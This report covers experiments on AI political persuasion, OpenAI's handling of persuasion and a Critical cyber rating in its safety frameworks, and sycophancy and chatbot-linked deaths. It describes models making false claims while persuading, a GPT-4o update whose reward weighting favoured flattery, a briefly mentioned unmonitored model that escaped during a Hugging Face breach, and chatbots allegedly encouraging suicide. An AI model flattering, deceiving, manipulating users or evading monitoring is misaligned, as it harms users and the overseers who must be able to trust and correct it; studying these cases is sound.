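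The uncertainty justifies spending on measurement before large new defences. In 2020, researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. Researchers could repeat the experiment with AI-made political content in a future election and measure trust as well as votes. They would need the platforms' cooperation, and Saifuddin Ahmed calls researchers' dependence on platforms for data "problematic".

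## What experiments on AI persuasion have found

Unlike the 2024 election studies, controlled experiments can isolate AI's effect on opinion, because researchers randomly choose who talks to a persuasive AI. Experiments since late 2024 have found that AI changes people's opinions, often by more than political ads or skilled human persuaders. It is much less clear that the same conversations would have this effect outside an experiment.

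### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of a paper that appeared in *Science*, reports the largest experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final ratings of those who talked to a model and those of a control group.

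Chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to use two techniques of human campaigners, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their experiences, worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, although much of the worry about AI propaganda has focused on tailored messages.

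The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the effect of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

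Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking software, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all the models' claims accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimates that a model combining the best of everything they tried would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be false.

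When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pressed for more and more factual claims eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

### Persuading voters before real elections

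Rand was also a senior author of a study in *Nature* in which chatbots tried to persuade voters to support one of the two main candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

In an experiment with 2,306 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video ads in earlier American elections. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him according to Waldron, or 2.3 according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because they had already heard a lot about both candidates, but the experiment can't confirm that.

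Facts were again important. When the researchers stopped the model from citing them, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. The researchers had told the models to be factual, yet those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments compared AI persuasion with no persuasion, or with ads that other researchers had tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI directly with people. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants chatted by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy issues.

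To find good human opponents, the team held a four-round persuasion tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth back. It also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
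|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, coached | About 16 hours of paid research and 8 of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader was reliably better than AI. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

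The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the same experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI to roughly the speed and reply length of elite debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. With these limits, the AI did exactly as well as coached debaters and probably still beat uncoached ones. The limits lowered its result by 4.2 points, while uncoached debaters had trailed the unrestricted AI by 6.0 points when compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment. The rules also held people back a little, since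 they couldn't paste in prepared text. A campaign worker with ready-made answers could reply much faster.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and canvassers raised it by 6.6p, so AI was more than three times as effective. However, the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie between 1.5p and 11.6p, so the ratio is much less certain than the finding that AI raised more. The canvassers were also typing, which is not how they usually work.

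### AI against campaign ads

Campaigns mostly buy ads, so it matters to them whether a chatbot persuades people better than an ad does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In its first experiment, AI increased the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 20.3 percentage points, while a 43-second video ad increased it by 13.5.

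On the minimum wage, AI moved a net 13.6% of people to oppose an increase. A technical fault had replaced the ad with a blank page, so the researchers estimated the ad's effect at 5.9% by adjusting a result from an earlier study to fit their new sample. That comparison is weaker evidence, but it also suggests that AI persuaded more people than the ad.

The chatbots had more time to persuade people than the tuition ad did. In a typical conversation they wrote 614 words, which takes more than two minutes to read, not counting the time the participant spent typing. The ad therefore probably changed more minds per minute of attention, and a campaign can show it to people who would never agree to debate a chatbot.

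A second experiment, in November 2025, compared newer models without an ad. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. The order was the same on both issues, which suggests that some models are generally more persuasive than others.

### Is it the amount of information?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because it can put far more information into a conversation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Participants who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell only about half as much.

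Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims made accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for that number, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and people. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making inaccurate ones.

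This is good evidence but not proof, because slowing the AI changed its speed, the length of its replies and its number of claims together, and any of the three could have mattered. Extra claims might persuade because each one adds something, because one of them suits the listener, or because a long list looks impressive.

Chen and colleagues provide the main evidence against a simple version of the theory. They used the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions changed much more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, for example by signing a petition. But a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person is already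 changing their mind, so this doesn't show that the suggestion persuaded anyone.

Results also conflict on whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger British experiments, conversation clearly increased persuasion, though tailoring added little.

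The volume of information therefore convincingly explains why AI is more persuasive than people in text chat, but it less reliably predicts which model or instruction will persuade most. This explanation may also apply more to opinions than to actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier finding that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation experiment, they told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

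### Will persuasiveness keep rising?

AI has clearly become more persuasive relative to people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a review by Huang and Wang of 121 older experiments, which found that AI and humans were about equally able to change attitudes. In an early study, Chen, Kalla, Le and others found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 and humans, but by August 2025 all four models they tested were more persuasive than ads made by humans. These comparisons used different issues, participants and opponents, so a growth rate can't be calculated from them.

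The 2025 British experiments give a better idea of what larger models would add. Across the models tested, the effect rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in training:

$$\Delta = 1.59\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_1}{C_0}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in points when effective computing power rises from $C_0$ to $C_1$. Ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points, and twice as much adds about half a point. Adding 10 points through size alone would take roughly two million times as much. If computing power grew fourfold every year, persuasiveness would rise steadily by about one point a year, much slower than the doubling seen in hacking or autonomy.

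Training after the first, general round can change persuasiveness much faster. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. This difference is larger than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had refined by their own methods. Progress is therefore likely to come in jumps when developers change their training methods, and a trend line fitted to model size could fail to predict those jumps.

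If the volume of information is the main cause of AI persuasion, human reading speed should eventually limit it. The AI already writes about 1,900 words per conversation (294 words per reply over about six and a half exchanges), which take about eight minutes to read. Doubling the number of claims at the same density would double the reading time. Returns may already be diminishing. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, while the gap between the slowed and full-speed AI works out to about 0.17 points per claim. The two designs differ, so this is only weak evidence. Better training could get around the reading limit by teaching the AI to choose stronger claims instead of making more of them.

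### From the laboratory to a campaign

Outside the laboratory, the biggest obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people's attention. In the contest with experts, participants earned about £12 an hour and talked for a median of 14 minutes. In the 2025 experiments, people could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. So paid volunteers will continue a political conversation with a chatbot once they have started, but Rand calls getting people to engage in the first place a high bar.

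A campaign's total effect depends on reach as well as persuasiveness. Suppose a chatbot moves opponents by 4 points and an ad moves them by 1, roughly the American figures. If 1% of opponents talk to the chatbot and half see the ad, the chatbot moves average opinion among all opponents by 0.04 points and the ad moves it by 0.5. The chatbot would have to reach one opponent in eight to match the ad. None of the large experiments described here measured how many people would reply to a campaign's chatbot and keep talking. Researchers could measure this in real campaigns, since some reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

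The effects shrank over time. In the 2025 British experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the effect remained in the American voter experiment, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the contest with experts, most of them about ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first.

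This decay is fast at first and then slow. If people had kept losing 60% of the effect every month, almost none of it would have remained after ten months. The small lasting change also makes it unlikely that participants had just told the researchers what they wanted to hear. For a campaign, a conversation in the last week should have several times the effect of one the previous winter. These experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect, which matters more when people talk to chatbots every day.

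The experiments were also limited to text. A human persuader might do better face to face, where warmth and standing count for more. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, which is some reason to doubt that speaking would let humans match the AI. But that research didn't compare a talking AI with a talking person. The contest with experts also didn't include friends, doctors or anyone else the listener already trusted.

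Real voters also hear opposing arguments, but in the large experiments each conversation had one persuader arguing one position. The results therefore don't show what happens when a rival answers, or when both campaigns use equally good AI and their effects partly cancel out. Researchers have tested whether discrediting the source makes it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. Labeling messages as AI-generated seems to have less effect, since another study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that it didn't make them less persuasive. A rival campaign would therefore probably gain more by convincing voters that a chatbot is partisan than by pointing out that it is a chatbot.

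## Which harms are severe enough to count

OpenAI stopped rating its models for persuasion in April 2025 because, it said, the risks "do not fit the criteria" of its policy on catastrophic risk. One of those criteria is severity. Under such policies, the developer first decides which harms are severe enough to cover, and only then tests models for the capabilities that could cause them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

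An entry test based on severity can exclude a harm with a higher expected cost than one it admits. Suppose one kind of incident happens every year and costs $1 billion, while another has a 0.1% chance each year of costing $300 billion. The second has a lower expected cost, $300 million a year, but only the second is severe enough for OpenAI's list. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers many smaller harms, and that a high severity requirement ensures the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Still, being on the list matters, because OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches a threshold in a listed category until its safeguards are good enough.

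### From four categories to three

Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can describe how advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI has or could build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the bar in deaths, injuries or dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
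5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI also created a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. The table shows what happened to each of the four categories from December 2023.

| Category in 2023 | Position since April 2025 | OpenAI's explanation |
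|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Could greatly increase the scale of attacks |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological on the research list | Nuclear work is largely classified and needs materials that are hard to get |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication on the research list | Runaway self-improvement may be irremediable; the other threat models are immature |
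| Persuasion | On neither list | Doesn't fit the criteria |

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and one at Critical creates a new route with no ready precedent. For biological and chemical threats, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. Critical means that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or, with the right equipment, complete the whole process itself.

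For AI self-improvement, a model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is much lower, at a doubling of the pace of research.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails, so outsiders have to work it out.

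Persuasion seems to pass the first test, which requires only a believable route to severe harm. During a pandemic, for example, a hostile government could use chatbots to talk millions of people out of taking a vaccine. Nobody has shown that this would work, but OpenAI doesn't require a demonstration for the capabilities it tracks.

Persuasion has more trouble meeting the measurement criterion and, on a strict reading, fails it. Experiments with tens of thousands of people have measured how far models move opinions, but it is hard to infer deaths or economic losses from a ten-point shift on a 100-point scale. Biology has a similar gap, since models matched top virologists on a written test but novices did no better in the laboratory with AI. Biologists can narrow this gap by watching novices attempt relevant laboratory work, but it would be unethical to set off a mass panic to study persuasion.

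Whether widespread harm is severe enough can depend on whether individual cases are added together. If a chatbot with 500 million users raised each user's yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 by encouraging dangerous behaviour, it would cause 5,000 deaths a year. Those deaths would meet the threshold if counted together, but not if each counted as a separate incident. Fraud could also meet it, since 40 million victims who lose $5,000 each lose $200 billion in total. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether to combine harms in this way. It also has no measure of damage to institutions, so a stolen election would count only if it led to deaths, injuries or economic losses.

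The fourth criterion covers new outcomes, but also old ones that become much cheaper or that new attackers can bring about. Propaganda can therefore meet it, even though governments were swaying public opinion long before 2021. In 2021 no small group could hold millions of separate conversations at once for little money, so an operation that did severe harm this way would meet the criterion. Most of the deceptive fakes in the 2024 elections would not, because a hired editor could have made them cheaply.

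Persuasion most clearly fails the fifth criterion. A campaign to change opinions usually takes time, which gives opponents a chance to answer, and much of its effect wears off within months. But some consequences last, such as deaths and votes cast before the effect wore off. Even so, when harm builds up over many conversations, developers and governments have time to step in before it reaches thousands of deaths.

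### Was OpenAI right to drop it?

OpenAI's explanation is mostly about where to deal with persuasion. The company argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It forbids people to use its products to manipulate political views, and it supports industry standards and state laws for recording where digital content came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools and investigates influence operations. These arguments about tractability may be right about who should act, but they don't show that the harm is too small to track.

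The decision also looks inconsistent with how OpenAI treats other capabilities. One reason it tracks AI self-improvement, which does harm only indirectly, is that the acceleration is "potentially irremediable". One could say the same of an election result changed by chatbots. Nuclear weapons are on the research list even though OpenAI can't fully study them outside classified settings. That list is partly for capabilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and persuasion fits that description well.

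Without routine tests, a developer could also miss a sudden rise in persuasiveness like the one researchers found between two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's research list does include one form of persuasion, since its definition of long-range autonomy covers social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). That would include talking an employee into revealing a password, but not persuading a voter of something false.

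The best defence of OpenAI's decision is that the list of harms that can block a release has to be short, because work on a poorly understood harm takes time away from weapons and hacking. Tests before release would also reveal little about an influence operation, which needs accounts, money and an audience. OpenAI can look for those things among its users after release.

It's also unclear how a developer would make a model less persuasive. Models in the British experiments were most persuasive when researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence, so making a model less persuasive might also make it worse at explaining things.

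These are good reasons not to let a persuasion score block a release, but they don't explain why persuasion is missing from the research list. OpenAI says it still studies the persuasive and emotional effects of its models. If persuasion were on the list, the company would also have committed to developing better tests and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible, and its internal Safety Advisory Group would receive the results of periodic reviews.

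### Rules that include manipulation

Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation in its Frontier Safety Framework, and the EU code requires signatories to assess it. OpenAI now lists it again too, in a second policy published in May 2026 to comply with the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). This policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

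OpenAI gives manipulation much lighter treatment than the other three. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the others and gives each three risk tiers. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Manipulation is therefore on one of OpenAI's lists but not the other, and neither policy sets a level of persuasiveness that would stop a release.

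The two policies also define severe harm very differently. The table includes the definition that O'Brien and colleagues used in their survey of AI safety experts.

| Source | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead in a single incident | $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident |
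| O'Brien and colleagues | More than 100 dead | $10 billion |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the bar in the Frontier Governance Framework is at least 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. The older definition also equates $100 million with one person killed or gravely injured, while the newer one equates $20 million with one death. OpenAI probably didn't intend to put a price on a life, but pathogens mainly kill people and cyberattacks mainly cost money, so the older definition makes it relatively harder for cyberattacks to qualify.

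Lowering the thresholds does little to bring manipulation under the rule if all the damage has to come from one incident. A manipulation campaign might consist of a million conversations that each do a little harm. It could qualify only if whoever applies the rule counted the whole campaign as one incident. The EU code avoids this problem by naming manipulation as a risk that developers must always assess.

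### The first Critical designation

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it determined that it could not rule out the higher Critical rating for an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had rated any model Critical.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them (zero-day exploits). It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

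Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

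In tests led by experts, Astra also built an attack on a well-protected browser. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can write dangerous exploits, but weaker evidence that it can do so for "many" critical systems, since the published account of the expert tests describes only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to make a judgment, and the cautious choice was sensible because waiting for successful attacks on dozens of systems would have meant developing a very capable hacking model under weaker protections.

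The rating concerned what Astra could do in tests, and OpenAI didn't claim that the model had caused severe harm or would probably do so. The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, so the rating alone didn't determine whether OpenAI could release Astra.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

If a model is Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

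OpenAI slowed development without halting it. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Many tasks involving Astra stayed on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

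On 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model came out two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber features at first.

Whether this complied with the rule depends partly on when the rule took effect. If it applied only from the formal designation, OpenAI could argue that the required safeguards were already in place. If it applied from 7 August, OpenAI kept developing a possibly Critical model for more than three weeks before publishing an account of the safeguards such a model needs. The framework calls for "extreme caution" even with models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, which favours the earlier date.

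The Critical threshold did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI hadn't rated any earlier model Critical. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The reported damage was also far below the level OpenAI calls severe. Yet the break-in led OpenAI to pause training before it had designated any model Critical. An incident too small to count as severe can still be good evidence that something worse could happen.

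### The rewrite that hasn't appeared

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and to better account for what future models can do and where they operate. The announcement didn't propose any new risk categories or mention persuasion.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It had also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So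 the three categories of April 2025 still seem to be the latest published list.

It's also unclear how OpenAI now organises the work behind the ratings. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

On 30 November, People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* described a different approach. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide thresholds for overall capability. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text:

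$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the successive pieces of a text, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each piece given the pieces before it. A model that always assigns the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

A threshold of this kind would apply regardless of what harm a model might cause, so nobody would first have to decide whether persuasion is severe enough to track. But it could easily miss changes in persuasiveness, because further training can make a model more persuasive without making it much better at predicting text. Developers would still need to test persuasion directly.

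## Sycophancy and companion-chatbot harms

In April 2025, the month it stopped rating its models for persuasion, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That episode and a series of deaths that families blame on chatbots are the main evidence that people who rank AI risks gave social influence too little weight.

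### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. To make each update, it trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

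The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified reward with two signals shows how this can happen:

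$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and $1-w$ is the weight on the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. Training favours flattery when $2w > 1-w$, or $w > 1/3$. If two changes would each raise $w$ from 0.2 to 0.3, either would be harmless alone, but making both would raise $w$ to 0.4 and make training favour flattery.

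OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who clicks thumbs-up right after reading an answer doesn't yet know whether the advice was good.

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, had its own experts try it, and checked it for safety. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The test scores were good and the users liked the model. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to confirm this, and it launched the update. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it relied on whether users were pleased.

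The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when other results looked good.

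### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after forming an intense attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it lacked proper safety measures and failed to respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others, on terms that were not immediately available, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). Google had denied any role in designing or managing Character.AI's model, according to *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the chatbots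 had contributed to Setzer's death.

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of the product. It also cites messages in which he described having suicidal thoughts since he was 11, years before he used ChatGPT (Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The chatbot could still have made things worse, and his earlier suicidal thoughts may have made him more vulnerable to it. The full chat logs that OpenAI gave the court are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's selection of messages.

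The first coordinated ChatGPT cases included five wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48, three of whom were adults, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August 2025, police said, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut. His mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026, a federal judge let a separate suit by Soelberg's own estate continue alongside the one brought by his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and didn't address whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

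A more recent case bears on whether later safeguards worked. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, died by suicide in April 2026, 23 days after he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, according to his parents. They allege that ChatGPT knew his age and had presented suicide in a harmful way during weeks of conversation about philosophy. They also say that police found no history of mental illness and identified these conversations as a contributing factor (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). If the family describes the police findings accurately, they are stronger evidence than a complaint alone, but they don't establish that he would have lived without the conversations.

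By 1 December 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The number of suits is a poor measure of harm. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The number also misses some harm, because many families who suspect a chatbot will never see the conversations or find a lawyer.

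A central legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, families would have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so those rules don't apply. In the Garcia case, the court treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open when the case settled.

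Character.AI may not survive as an independent company. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and the court approved the rules for bidding on its assets on 4 November, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property, and Character.AI expected a sale by late November or early December, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

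### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of users show signs of distress in their conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman had just put weekly users at 800 million, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The last column multiplies each share by that number.

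| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. Not all of these people were looking for help, although Windows Central described the 560,000 as users turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. Someone with mania, for example, might be asking it to check a business plan.

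Some of the people counted may not be in distress. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives, and when a condition is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce a large share of the flags. Suppose 0.05% of users actually show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and about 43% of those flags would be wrong.

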